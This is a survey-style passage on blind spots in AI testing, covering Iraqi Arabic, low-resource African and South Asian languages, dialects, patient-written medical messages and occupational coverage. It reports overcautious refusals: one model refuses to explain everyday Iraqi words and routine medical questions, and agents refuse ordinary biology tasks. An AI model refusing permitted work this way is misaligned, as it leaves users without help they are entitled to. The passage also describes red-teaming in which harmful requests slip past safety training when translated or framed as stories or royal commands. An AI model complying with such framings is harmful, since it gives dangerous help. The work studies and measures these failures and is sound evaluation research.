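Language models do not give a confidence score that could be used to build a pool, and an open-ended answer takes longer to check than a label. *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (Song, Ding and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by using multiple-choice questions. Its pool is 28.8 million paragraphs from English Wikipedia. Another model, GPT-4o, writes questions from a paragraph and rewords them, producing 25 per paragraph.

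The search begins with 40 paragraphs spread over 13 subject areas. If the model under test gets more than half the questions on a paragraph wrong, the program looks for similar paragraphs and tests 40 of those, and so on until the budget runs out. It stops searching around a paragraph if the similar ones produce few errors. Across eight models, the average error rate on questions found this way was 38%, compared with 30% for AutoBencher, an earlier tool that also writes questions from Wikipedia.

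These failures are close to unknown unknowns, since a model that fails most rewordings of a question isn't failing because of one phrase. But they may not be confident errors, because the multiple-choice format forces a definite answer and the program counts wrong answers without checking whether the model repeats the same one. Bansal and Weld's objection also applies, because the search moves towards text that resembles earlier errors. Its rule doesn't favour finding a new kind of mistake over finding another obscure fact of the same kind.

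Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, study what to do after finding a few errors. They use online comments already labelled for toxicity and the internal signals of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Their program asks a person whether selected comments belong to the same group and learns to recognise the rest. For comments that readers had reacted to with "disagree", 250 answers out of a possible 12,504 were enough for 85.8% accuracy. Groups defined by identity, such as comments about Christians, were easier to learn than those defined by readers' reactions. The method helps a developer find how far a known problem extends, but it requires correct labels for the whole collection.

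### What the pool leaves out

In all the classifier experiments, the researchers put the missing group into the pool. For example, they trained on black dogs and searched among dogs of all colours, and Han and colleagues gave all six classes equal space in the test pictures. These experiments show that a program can find a group missing from the training data when the pool contains examples of that group. If the pool had come from the same biased source as the training data, it would have contained no white dogs for a partitioning rule or bandit to find.

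Unlabelled data make the problem smaller, because a developer can collect far more inputs than it can afford to label. A pool of a million messages would contain about 100 from the region described earlier, which holds 1 in 10,000 messages. The program still has to separate those 100 from the rest. If they form their own group, each check there has an 80% chance of finding an error. If they sit in a group of 10,000 messages that the model otherwise handles well, only 0.8% of the group are errors, and the program needs about 370 checks there for a 95% chance of finding one. Rare regions are likely to end up in large groups, because the candidate descriptions come from common combinations of features.

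Going beyond the pool requires writing new inputs. Rainbow Teaming does this for language models by filling a grid of prompt types. *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (Lippmann, Spaan and Yang, 2025) starts from confident errors already found. A person or a larger model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, guesses what caused an error, then guesses at a different weakness on the same topic that has not yet been observed. For example, a classifier that misreads "dejected" may also misread "despairing". The person or model writes training examples for both guesses, and the researchers retrain the classifier on them.

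The method reduced confident errors by 19% on average over three text tasks, with little change in accuracy. Examples from GPT-3.5 Turbo reduced them by 22% and examples from people by 16%, though people did better on tasks they found familiar. In a preliminary experiment, Lippmann and colleagues planted blind spots in a model and showed that the method could shrink them. They claim only indirect evidence of this in the main experiments, because nobody knew where those models' blind spots were. The test inputs came from the same collections as the training data, though a program had altered words or letters in some of them. The 19% figure therefore doesn't measure how many errors remain on inputs unlike anything in those collections.

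## Languages and dialects that safety tests left out

A search can only find failures on the kinds of input in its pool, and most safety tests for language models are in English. Many tests exist in Arabic, but nearly all use Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety found in newspapers and official documents. Recent dialect tests cover Egyptian, Levantine, Gulf and Moroccan Arabic but leave out Iraqi, which tens of millions of people speak. Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), in *Mizan*, built a benchmark for Iraqi Arabic and released the results in September 2026.

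### Seven questions about everyday Iraqi words

The benchmark has 340 items in two tracks: 75 in standard Arabic, and 265 on Iraqi Arabic and Iraqi public life. The team wrote every item from scratch, because a translated question tests the translator's phrasing more than the way Iraqis talk. People have not finished grading the 150 items that ask for free-form writing, so the published scores cover only the other 190. These are 140 multiple-choice questions and 50 simulated official letters from which a model must extract details such as the reference number and the action required.

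Alseelawi and Aljumaily tested 27 systems. Nine had perfect scores on the standard track, but none scored above 84.9 on the Iraqi track, where most systems scored 14 to 18 points lower. GPT-6 Astra, which they tested three days after OpenAI released it, scored 100 on the standard track and 84.4 on the Iraqi track.

Among the leading systems, almost all of that gap comes from the letters rather than the dialect. The Iraqi score averages three parts: understanding the dialect, knowing facts about Iraq, and reading the letters. No system scored above 56.4 on the letters, which the standard track doesn't include. Astra scored 53.7 on them, so it must have averaged more than 99 on the dialect and knowledge questions. Some smaller models did struggle with the dialect itself, for instance by confusing the Iraqi word *hwaya* ("many") with the standard *hiwaya* ("hobby").

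Alseelawi and Aljumaily also conclude that models built for Arabic are really built for standard Arabic. They compare two such models with Ministral 8B, a general model of similar size, which scored about ten points higher on both the Iraqi and standard tracks. The two Arabic models were therefore weaker overall, not just on Iraqi Arabic, and both ran in a compressed form that can lower quality.

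The refusals are stronger evidence of a failure that earlier tests could not have caught. Claude Fable 5, a frontier model from Anthropic with extra safety measures, scored perfectly on the standard track but came sixteenth overall. It refused seven Iraqi items, six of them among the 50 comprehension questions. The refused questions were about the meanings of everyday words, including *hassa* ("now"), *khosh* ("good") and *jahhal* ("children"). Each time, the model returned only a refusal code in the category "cyber" and a note about restrictions on harmful cyber content.

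An empty reply can also come from a broken connection or a limit on output length, and the team had already withdrawn two other published runs because of technical failures. To rule out these causes, they retried the questions with four times the output allowance. They ran the test three times and got refusals on the same seven items. They then sent the questions both through the gateway they used for other models and directly to Anthropic, and got the same refusal code both ways. The other 26 systems, including two Claude models without the extra measures, refused none of the 190 items.

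Alseelawi and Aljumaily suggest, but did not test, that the safety training contained no Iraqi Arabic, so ordinary words looked like anomalies. The model answered the other 44 comprehension questions, nearly all correctly, so Iraqi Arabic alone was not enough to trigger a refusal. Since the system produced no text, a separate filter may have blocked the questions before the model began to write. In that case Anthropic would need to fix the filter, and adding more dialect to the model's training might not help. Asking about the same words in a different sentence, or about their Standard Arabic equivalents, would help identify the trigger.

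An Iraqi who asks what *khosh* means can see that the system refused, but Anthropic would have missed these refusals if it had tested only in standard Arabic, where the model refused no questions. The existing Arabic benchmarks contained no inputs of this kind.

The pilot has only 50 items in each part, so scores are uncertain by about ten points either way. All the questions are public, so later models may train on them, and none are in the dialect of Mosul. The 50 safety items are among those not yet graded, so the benchmark doesn't yet measure whether models give harmful answers in Iraqi Arabic. Both authors belong to the national team developing Iraq's own language model and argue that the state should test any model on their scale before buying it, so they have an interest in showing that existing models fall short. But anyone with access to the model can check the seven refusals by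 submitting the same questions.

### Harmful requests in languages with little training text

A model can also fail in the opposite way, by answering a request that it should refuse. In 2023, researchers reported that GPT-4 and other leading models were more likely to comply with a harmful request when it was translated into a low-resource language, one with little digital text to train on. *LSR* (Faruna, 2026) describes later work that found safety training in English carried over poorly to such languages.

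In January 2026, Faruna tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with 14 harmful requests in each of five languages. The model refused about 90% of them in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, which has about two million speakers. Each request accounts for about seven percentage points, so the difference between Hausa and Igala is less than one request and could be chance. The drop from English is too large to explain that way.

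But the requests differed in framing as well as language. The English ones were blunt, such as asking how to kill someone without being caught. The others put the same intent into a story, a royal command or a request to record folklore, and models often comply with requests framed that way in English too. The program also recognised refusals mainly by English phrases such as "I cannot", so it would have counted a long refusal written in Hausa as compliance. Both choices probably make the drop look larger than it was.

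*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger exercise that found smaller differences between languages. Government institutes from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, France, the United Kingdom and several other members of an international network tested two older open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages with up to 699 prompts each. Human graders found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's, but the report doesn't identify which model got which score. Other languages mostly scored below English, by no more than 10 to 15 points.

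Both models were weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of these prompts acceptably. Japanese has a great deal of digital text, so a shortage of text can't fully explain these results. On privacy, the English responses were worse than those in several other languages. Of 496 Farsi responses, 21 were unacceptable when the same model's English response was acceptable, and six were equally unacceptable in both languages. These figures come from single runs, usually with few graders per language.

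The joint exercise used ready-made prompts, many of them translated from English, which may be one reason its differences are smaller than Faruna's. It also included harmless prompts, which are easier to handle acceptably. A test that relies on literal translation can include a language but miss the way people write it. An English name in a Farsi sentence produces a mixture that few people would type, and many Farsi speakers write to chatbots in an informal style that the formal translations did not use.

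Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe*, looked for both kinds of failure in 12 South Asian languages, including Hindi, Tamil, Odia and Urdu. They wrote 500 prompts in English about subjects such as caste, religion and health, and native speakers translated them. A quarter of the prompts were harmless controls. Ten models produced 60,000 responses. GPT-4o labelled 18.7% of them unsafe, 18.4% refusals, and the rest safe or ambiguous.

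Mistral 7B gave unsafe responses to 45.5% of all prompts, but it also refused 77 of the 125 harmless prompts in Punjabi. Some of those 77 responses may have been statements that the model could not use Punjabi, which a grader could reasonably label a refusal. Grok-3, one of the best models, gave unsafe responses only 1% of the time.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri emphasise that a prompt received the same label in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time. This is a strict measure, because even if a model gave each translation the prompt's usual label 85% of the time, with independent lapses, all 12 labels would match for only about 14% of prompts. The labels also contain errors. When bilingual people checked 3,000 responses, their agreement with GPT-4o's labels was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 12.8% figure therefore shows that labels vary, but it overstates how differently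 a model behaves across languages.

### Dialect and stated identity in English

Safety tests in English can also miss people who don't write standard English, such as patients who describe their symptoms informally. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared how models respond when users state their identity and when their dialect implies it. They gave two small open models 2,219 openings of Wikipedia sentences, such as one about criticism of anarchism, and asked for a one-sentence response. In some versions the user said he was a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In others the instruction imitated African American English or Singlish, the informal English of Singapore, with no mention of identity. The control was a plain instruction in standard English.

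Qwen3-VL-8B never refused. Gemma 3 12B failed to complete the task 1,743 times, with 38 outright refusals and 1,705 evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. It evaded 630 times (28% of the prompts) when the user said he was Black and 116 times (5%) when the instruction was in African American English.

Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", but the control casts doubt on the name. With a plain instruction and no stated identity, Gemma evaded 95 times, slightly less often than with African American English. Only Singlish, with 16 evasions, produced fewer than the control. Most of the change came from leaving out the sentence about identity. The prompts were also harmless, so a lower refusal rate means that Gemma answered more harmless requests.

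The dialect responses did differ in tone. Gemma and Qwen described a former congressman's crimes vaguely to users who said they were Black or Singaporean, and bluntly when the instruction was in dialect. On average, responses to Singlish were slightly more negative about their subjects than responses to the controls. A test that counted only refusals would miss these differences even if it included dialect inputs. The dialect was artificial, since the researchers drafted one line for each with a language model's help and checked it against linguistic guides. The experiment shows how the models react to a few dialect markers, which may differ from how they treat people who speak that way.

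### How a useless answer passes as a safe one

Suppose a tester asks a model in Yoruba how to commit a crime, and the model replies with unrelated phrases. It would pass a test that counts harmful responses but fail one that counts refusals. Neither count would show that the model did not understand the question.

Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, wrote or adapted 400 harmful requests in English, many about Nigerian politics and ethnic relations, and had them translated into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole with much English vocabulary. They gave the requests to six models, and native speakers scored a sample of 2,160 responses, 120 for each model in each language. The graders marked whether each response was harmful and, separately, whether it showed that the model had understood the request. The table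 gives the results for three of the six models.

| Model | Language | Refused | Harmful | Understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | English | 47% | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-4o mini | Yoruba | 1% | 41% | 72% |
| GPT-4o mini | Nigerian Pidgin | 37% | 23% | 55% |
| Qwen3 32B | English | 34% | 13% | 99% |
| Qwen3 32B | Yoruba | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen3 32B | Nigerian Pidgin | 27% | 28% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | English | 69% | 13% | 98% |
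| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yoruba | 55% | 6% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Nigerian Pidgin | 67% | 12% | 98% |

Qwen3 had the lowest share of harmful responses in Yoruba of the six models, but it understood only 8% of the requests. Aya 101, which was trained on 101 languages including Yoruba, shows the same effect on a larger scale. Its share of harmful responses fell from 60% in English to 25% in Yoruba, while the share of requests it understood fell from 68% to 28%. Both fell by almost the same proportion, so Aya's lower rate of harmful responses in Yoruba seems to reflect poorer understanding rather than greater caution.

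The joint exercise produced a similar case in French. A prompt told the model never to discuss space travel and then asked it to decode a scrambled question about the first crewed Moon landing. The model passed because it decoded the question wrongly, as one about the world's largest country. In Telugu, a model answered a question about a Japanese family with an incoherent passage that switched into English and discussed an American film star. The organisers added a "not applicable" label for such responses partway through the exercise.

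Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AFRIGUARD*, call this pattern "incidental non-assistance". They tested models in ten African languages, including Hausa and Yoruba, with about 1,000 prompts in each, half of them harmless by design. GPT-5.6 Sol graded a sample of each model's responses from 0 to 100 for safety and, separately, for language quality.

Safety and language scores tended to fall together. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76 for safety in English and 32 in the African languages, while its language score fell from 74 to 8. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 86 for language in the African languages, and its safety score was 97, compared with 99 in English. The grader, GPT-5.6 Sol, comes from the same family as Luna, and graders can favour the style of related models. A grader that reads Wolof poorly may also mistake bad language for bad judgement. Azime and colleagues had human graders check a sample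 of Sol's grades.

Automated graders make errors even when the test contains the right inputs. In the joint exercise, the automated grader disagreed with people on 18.9% of Japanese responses and 15% of Telugu ones. Most often, they disagreed because the grader accepted a response that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. In Farsi, it missed refusals that didn't come at the start, but polite refusals in Farsi often begin with an explanation. Adding a language to the test set covers inputs that were missing, but some failures will go unmeasured unless the graders understand the language too.

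### Untransferred safety training or weak comprehension

Researchers offer two explanations for the failures in low-resource languages. One is that safety training did not transfer, so a model that learned to refuse mainly from English examples understands a harmful request in Yoruba but does not refuse it. The other is that the model understands the language too poorly to recognise the harm in a request or give useful help with it. Harmful responses should rise in languages the model understands if training did not transfer, while refusals and useful harmful responses should both fall if comprehension is weak.

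GPT-4o mini fits the first explanation. In Yoruba it understood 72% of the requests, refused almost none and gave harmful responses to 41%, compared with 18% in English. With 120 responses in each language, chance would rarely produce a difference that large. The model scored only 50% for understanding English, but it also refused 47% of the English requests, and the two figures add up to nearly all of its responses. Graders may not have counted a bare refusal as understanding. In that case the English score is too low, and the scores don't show that the model understands Yoruba better than English.

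Qwen3's results suggest a different explanation in each language. In Yoruba it understood almost nothing. In Pidgin it understood 87% of the requests, and its rate of harmful responses was 28%, compared with 13% in English. Llama 3.3 70B falls between these two cases. It understood only 31% of the Yoruba requests, refused none and gave harmful responses to 31%. Graders scored comprehension and harmfulness separately, so the two 31% figures may not cover exactly the same responses, but the model seems to have complied with most of what it understood. Partial comprehension can be the worst case, since the model understands enough to help but misses the signs that it should refuse.

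Neither failure is inevitable. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood 92% of the Yoruba requests and gave harmful responses to 6%, though Anyanwu and colleagues could not tell which part of its training was responsible. Its results also suggest caution about Faruna's figures. Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 55% of the Yoruba requests, about the same share as its successor in Faruna's test. Faruna counted every response that was not a refusal as compliance. By that measure, 45% of the earlier model's responses were failures, but native speakers found only 6% harmful. The models and requests differ, but the comparison suggests that many responses are neither refusals nor harmful.

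Faruna argues that poor comprehension cannot be the cause, because the requests were written directly in each language without machine translation. Natural wording removes one obstacle to comprehension, but a model can still misunderstand it, and Faruna did not measure whether the models did. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri ran 5,000 of their prompts through two standard tokenizers, programs that split text into units for a model, and both recognised every unit. This shows that the tokenizers could process the scripts, but it is little evidence that the ten models understood the sentences, and those models used different tokenizers.

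The African-language benchmark tests comprehension more directly, because models also had to label each prompt as safe or unsafe. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, a model adapted to African languages, averaged 90.6% on a measure of this labelling that penalises both missed harm and false alarms. Yet its own responses in those languages scored only 55 for safety and 46 for language quality. Poor comprehension can't explain those low scores, though difficulty writing the languages might.

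Azime and colleagues then trained two small models on examples of good responses, including refusals, in the African languages. Both models produced fewer garbled non-answers and more proper refusals. This supports adding such examples, but the training taught the models both to refuse and to write the languages, so the result doesn't show which ability they had lacked. Asking a model to translate each request into English before answering it would be a cleaner test. If the translation is accurate and the model still complies, comprehension is not the problem.

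The distinction matters when a developer updates a model. If safety training did not transfer to a language, the model already gives harmful answers, and a test with competent graders will catch them. A model that doesn't understand the language may pass the same test and become dangerous once its language skills improve. Qwen3's results in Pidgin suggest that if a later version learned Yoruba equally well without further safety training, harmful responses in Yoruba could rise from 1% to something closer to 28%.

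## Medical advice and the messages patients write

Even in a language that a model knows well, patients may write in ways that its tests leave out. Developers often measure medical ability with licensing exam questions, such as those in MedQA. These questions usually set out the patient's history and test results in a tidy paragraph, but *Beyond MedQA* (2025) notes that a doctor at a first appointment has to ask for these facts. Patients who write to a chatbot may leave some of them out, mistype others, or write mostly about what they fear is wrong.

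Few tests use such messages. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites two reviews of the research. The first found that only 5% of 519 language model evaluations published up to early 2024 used data from real patient care. The second covered 4,609 studies up to late 2025 and found 19 prospective randomised trials that used real-world data.

### Typos, extra spaces and dramatic wording

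Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, changed patients' messages in ways that should make no medical difference and checked whether models gave the same advice. The researchers, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used 61 patient questions attached to cancer case summaries that GPT-4 had written, and 147 health questions posted on Reddit. They made nine altered versions of each. For five, they used simple text rules to add typos, extra spaces or exclamation marks, or to put the whole message in capitals or lower case. For the other four, they used Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to rewrite the message in uncertain or colourful language, or to swap or remove references to the patient's gender.

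Four models answered each version three times: GPT-4, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3 8B and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. Llama 3 8B then recorded whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, whether it advised seeing a clinician, and whether it assigned a clinical resource. Because models sometimes change their advice even when the message stays the same, the researchers reran the original messages to measure how often this happened and counted only the changes beyond that rate. The table gives these extra changes in percentage points for five of the nine versions. The last column gives the extra cases in which a model switched to telling patients to manage at home when clinicians thought they needed care.

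| Change to the message | Home-care advice changed | Clinician advice changed | Resource advice changed | Wrongly kept at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 2.9 |

Across all nine versions, home-care advice changed in about 7 more cases per 100, and about 4 per 100 were patients the model wrongly advised to stay at home. The colourful versions had the largest effect, but they were 10% to 15% longer than the originals, so the rewriting may have altered some of the medical content. Extra spaces can't have altered the content, but they still changed home-care advice by 6.4 points.

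After the researchers added extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men. Gaps also appeared when the researchers removed all references to gender and grouped patients by the gender each model guessed. The models may be reacting to ways of writing that they associate with women.

Exam questions contain no messages like these, so tests built from them never sampled this kind of input. Adding the messages to a test might not have revealed the problem, because some advice got worse and some got better, leaving overall accuracy unchanged. Gourabathina and colleagues found the harm by counting errors that reduced care separately from the rest.

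They also turned 1,333 exam-style cases into conversations and report that the problem is worse in that format, but their figures don't support this. Diagnostic accuracy fell by 7.6 points in multi-turn conversations and by 7.5 points when the models read the same cases as plain descriptions.

The published rates are averages over three runs, so they don't separate confident errors from inconsistent ones. The study tested four models that are now old, and it had no doctors respond to the altered messages. Gourabathina and colleagues cite research linking patients' tone to the care that doctors give them, so human clinicians may show some of the same shift. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) offers data for comparing models with clinicians.

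Patients who sound certain may also get worse advice. According to *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025), GPT-4o became less accurate when a prompt stated someone else's opinion as fact, and the paper advises users to hedge. A patient who writes that a relative is certain it's only a migraine could get a worse answer than one who writes that it might be a migraine.

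### When the public asks the questions

Gourabathina and colleagues used software to alter existing messages. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, had 1,298 people in the UK write their own. Each participant read a scenario, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and imagined being that patient. They chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the best action for each, and four others listed the relevant conditions.

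The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group relied on internet searches or their own knowledge. Each group supplied 600 responses.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the best action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

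The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with about 95% when they had the full scenario. Much of that drop came from what people left out. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user supplied more symptoms later in only seven of those 16.

The larger loss came after the model replied, when people made their decisions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

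These two losses need different tests. The exam questions didn't include incomplete messages, but a developer can add them. Adding them still wouldn't measure the second loss, because a test that scores the model's reply doesn't record what the reader does with it. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) similarly argues that no benchmark, however well designed, can establish whether a good score leads to a good outcome.

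The researchers also checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted these results. They picked 236 MedQA exam questions on the same conditions, and the models usually scored above the 60% pass mark. The scores were largely unrelated to how people did with the same model on the same scenario. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

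Simulated patients were little better at predicting how real participants would do. In 300 conversations, the researchers had a language model play the patient in a scenario and consult one of the three models. The simulated patients chose the right action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much more often than the real participants did. Their answers also varied less than people's. For 26 of the 30 pairs of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. The simulated scores for naming conditions had no relationship to the human scores.

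One likely reason is that a model playing a patient reports symptoms clearly and recognises a good suggestion, so it avoids both of the losses that affected people. Most medical safety benchmarks still use synthetic scenarios, according to *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026), which used them too, for reproducibility and ethical reasons.

Some of the bad advice was definite. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The model correctly told one of them to seek emergency care, but told the other to lie down in a dark room. One participant in the study explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

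The participants were not ill, and Bean and colleagues collected the data in 2024 with models that are now outdated. They expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether users will benefit. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) is more encouraging about the replies themselves. Clinicians who did not know which group a session came from rated 93.7% of sessions with an agent that helps patients prepare for appointments as medically safe, compared with 96.4% of control sessions, a difference that was not statistically significant. Preparing for an appointment is a safer task than deciding whether to seek care, because the patient is about to see a doctor anyway. The ratings also cover only the conversation, and most of the failures in the earlier study came after the model had made a correct suggestion.

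### A test with 307,000 calls

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of more than 300,000 real interactions. That size matches a study by Hippocratic AI, whose agents telephone patients. In *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, 6,234 licensed US clinicians evaluated over 307,000 calls with the company's agent. The agent gives patients information, follows up after care and does administrative work, but does not diagnose. Nurses reviewed the calls that evaluators flagged, and physicians decided the difficult cases. Bhimani (2025), the company's chief medical officer, gives the total as 307,038.

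If this is the study the report refers to, the word "real" needs a qualification. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026), also from the company, describes these calls as testing by clinicians before deployment, so the callers were not patients. About 96% of the clinicians were nurses, who averaged about 49 calls each. A nurse acting as a patient knows which symptoms matter, and so probably leaves out less than Bean and colleagues' participants did. Even with a very large number of inputs, the study may have missed a whole kind of caller.

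Trials of AMIE, Google's medical chatbot, suggest that patients respond to it differently from patient actors, who are not discussing their own health. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) reports that patients in a clinical trial rated AMIE's empathy considerably lower than patient actors had.

Hippocratic AI has since collected data from patients, and Mukherjee and colleagues argue that live calls reveal failures that prepared data misses. The agent may mishear the name of a drug, swap two digits in a blood pressure reading, or mistake someone else in the room for the patient. These errors, which are absent from written tests, are a good source of unknown unknowns because a model can reason correctly from a misheard dose and state the result confidently.

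The company reports a clinical safety score of 99.9% across more than 10 million patient calls. If that means one call in 1,000 contained a clinical error, about 10,000 calls did. The company also reports errors on laboratory results and vital signs in 0.01% of cases, compared with 18% for GPT-4o. That comparison comes from the company's own audits, and it is between a system of more than 30 supporting models and a single general-purpose model. Audits can also count only the errors that the auditors recognise.

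### The same answer for different people

The same reply may be safe for one reader and dangerous for another. Skipping breakfast to lose weight, for example, is harmless for most adults but risky for someone who takes insulin. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters by scoring the same answers with and without information about the person asking.

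Researchers used Reddit posts to write 48 questions about health and personal finance that anyone might ask, and gave them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Health care and financial advice professionals wrote profiles of people with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as income, debt, illness and isolation. OpenAI's o3 then rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and once for the person in the profile.

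Without the profile, the answers scored about 5 (safe). With it, they scored 5 to 6 for people with low vulnerability and about 3 (somewhat unsafe) for people with high vulnerability. The pattern was the same for all three models and both subjects. For people in the middle group, only the health answers scored lower, by about a point.

In practice, people might mention their circumstances and so get better advice. To test this, the researchers added one, three or five facts from each profile to the question. Even with five facts, the ratings of answers for highly vulnerable people rose only from about 3 to nearly 4, a point below the generic rating. It made little difference whether the researchers chose the facts that professionals thought most relevant or those that users said they were most likely to mention. On average, the two sets of five shared 4.5 facts on health and 3.75 on finance.

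The first experiment kept the questions and answers the same and changed only the grader's information, so the failures were on inputs the test already included but had gone unmeasured. The exact size of the drop is uncertain, because Kempermann and colleagues did not check o3's ratings against those of human experts. A model that has just read about a person's debts and illness may rate an answer lower for that reason alone. The rating also partly depends on whether the answer includes adequate safeguards, so it doesn't show whether the low-scoring answers were confident or hedged.

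An earlier benchmark, *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025), also found that models fail to adapt to what is safe for a particular user.

### Specialists and safety filters

General medical exams also leave out much of what specialists do. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) tested six models on 2,069 open-ended questions that 32 specialist physicians wrote and reviewed, covering 26 clinical departments. The models averaged 57.2% overall and 54.7% on the safety part, at a time when leading models had nearly perfect scores on licensing exams.

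Other specialists can't get an answer. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) tested the model that refused to explain everyday Iraqi words and found that it also refused ordinary medical questions. On a test of rare diseases, it most often refused cases of inherited metabolic disorders that a doctor would diagnose from a routine list of symptoms. On MedQA, it refused questions about anatomy, physiology and pharmacology that medical students answer every year.

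Anthropic describes a filter for biology and chemistry that targets knowledge useful to attackers, such as how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's shell. The refused questions don't resemble that. Either the filter blocks questions well outside its stated purpose, or something Anthropic hasn't described caused the refusals. Testing from outside could not determine which explanation is correct.

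As with the Iraqi questions, the developer can easily miss refusals that users see. Anthropic reports that its safeguards affect fewer than 5% of sessions on average, well below the rates in the study. Refusals concentrated in a few specialties would barely change that average. But MedQA is one of the best-known medical tests, so anyone could have counted refusals on its questions.

Biologists have the same problem with other companies' models. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tests AI agents on tasks that hide a biological threat and on routine, legitimate research tasks. Agents refused a significant share of the routine tasks, and the rates varied widely between providers. One reason, according to *BioTIER* (2026), is that some developers block whole categories of biology as a precaution, while others allow more and accept a greater risk of misuse.

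A model that answers every request, including dangerous ones, has the lowest possible refusal rate, so a low rate isn't good in itself. *RefusalBench* (2026), which compares 19 leading models on biological research prompts, uses Youden's J. In its basic form, this is the share of dangerous requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. A model that refuses 90% of dangerous requests and 20% of harmless ones scores 0.7, and one that refuses everything scores 0. *RefusalBench* also notes that companies advertise falling rates of false refusal, but that no shared evidence supports these claims for scientific work.

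Safety tests that count only refusals can miss a different weakness in tools for clinicians. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites research in which models trained to refuse often failed to detect factual errors in clinical documents. A doctor using such a model to check a patient's notes would get no warning of any error it missed.

### Occupations in usage data and in tests

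Published studies of how people use AI at work mostly rely on O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of 923 occupations and about 18,800 tasks. *Working with AI* (2025) reports that Anthropic and Google, for example, have each matched conversations with their models to these tasks. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) instead examined instructions for AI agents that people had published on GitHub, a site for sharing code. These instructions came mostly from technically skilled early adopters but covered nearly the full range of occupations.

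*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) sorted 452 public benchmarks by O*NET's 41 broad work activities and found at least one for 24 of them. The other 17 are physical or managerial. A chatbot can't do physical work, but managers can ask it for advice. Some of the 24 have very little coverage. For example, "Developing Objectives and Strategies" has two benchmarks, one of which is a bar exam.

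The benchmark counts can also overstate how well the tests cover a category. "Assisting and Caring for Others" has 21 benchmarks, including HealthBench, a set of health conversations. But the list also includes general-knowledge exams, a translation test and WMDP, which measures knowledge that could help someone build weapons. None of these contains anything like a message from a care worker.

Benchmarks built around jobs are narrow too. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) drew its tasks from a pool covering 287 occupations, or 31% of the total. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports a score of 0.88 for economists, but its questions cover only two of the ten work activities relevant to that job, so the score does not measure performance on the other eight.

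These sources can't show what share of professional users fall outside the tests. The GitHub data show which jobs people have built agents for, but not how often they use those agents. The benchmark counts show whether a test exists for a job, but not whether its questions resemble what people in that job ask, a point *Working with AI* makes about hand-written tasks in general. Most of these benchmarks also score whether an answer is correct, so even if one included a pharmacist's question, the developer might still not know how often its safety filter blocks pharmacists.

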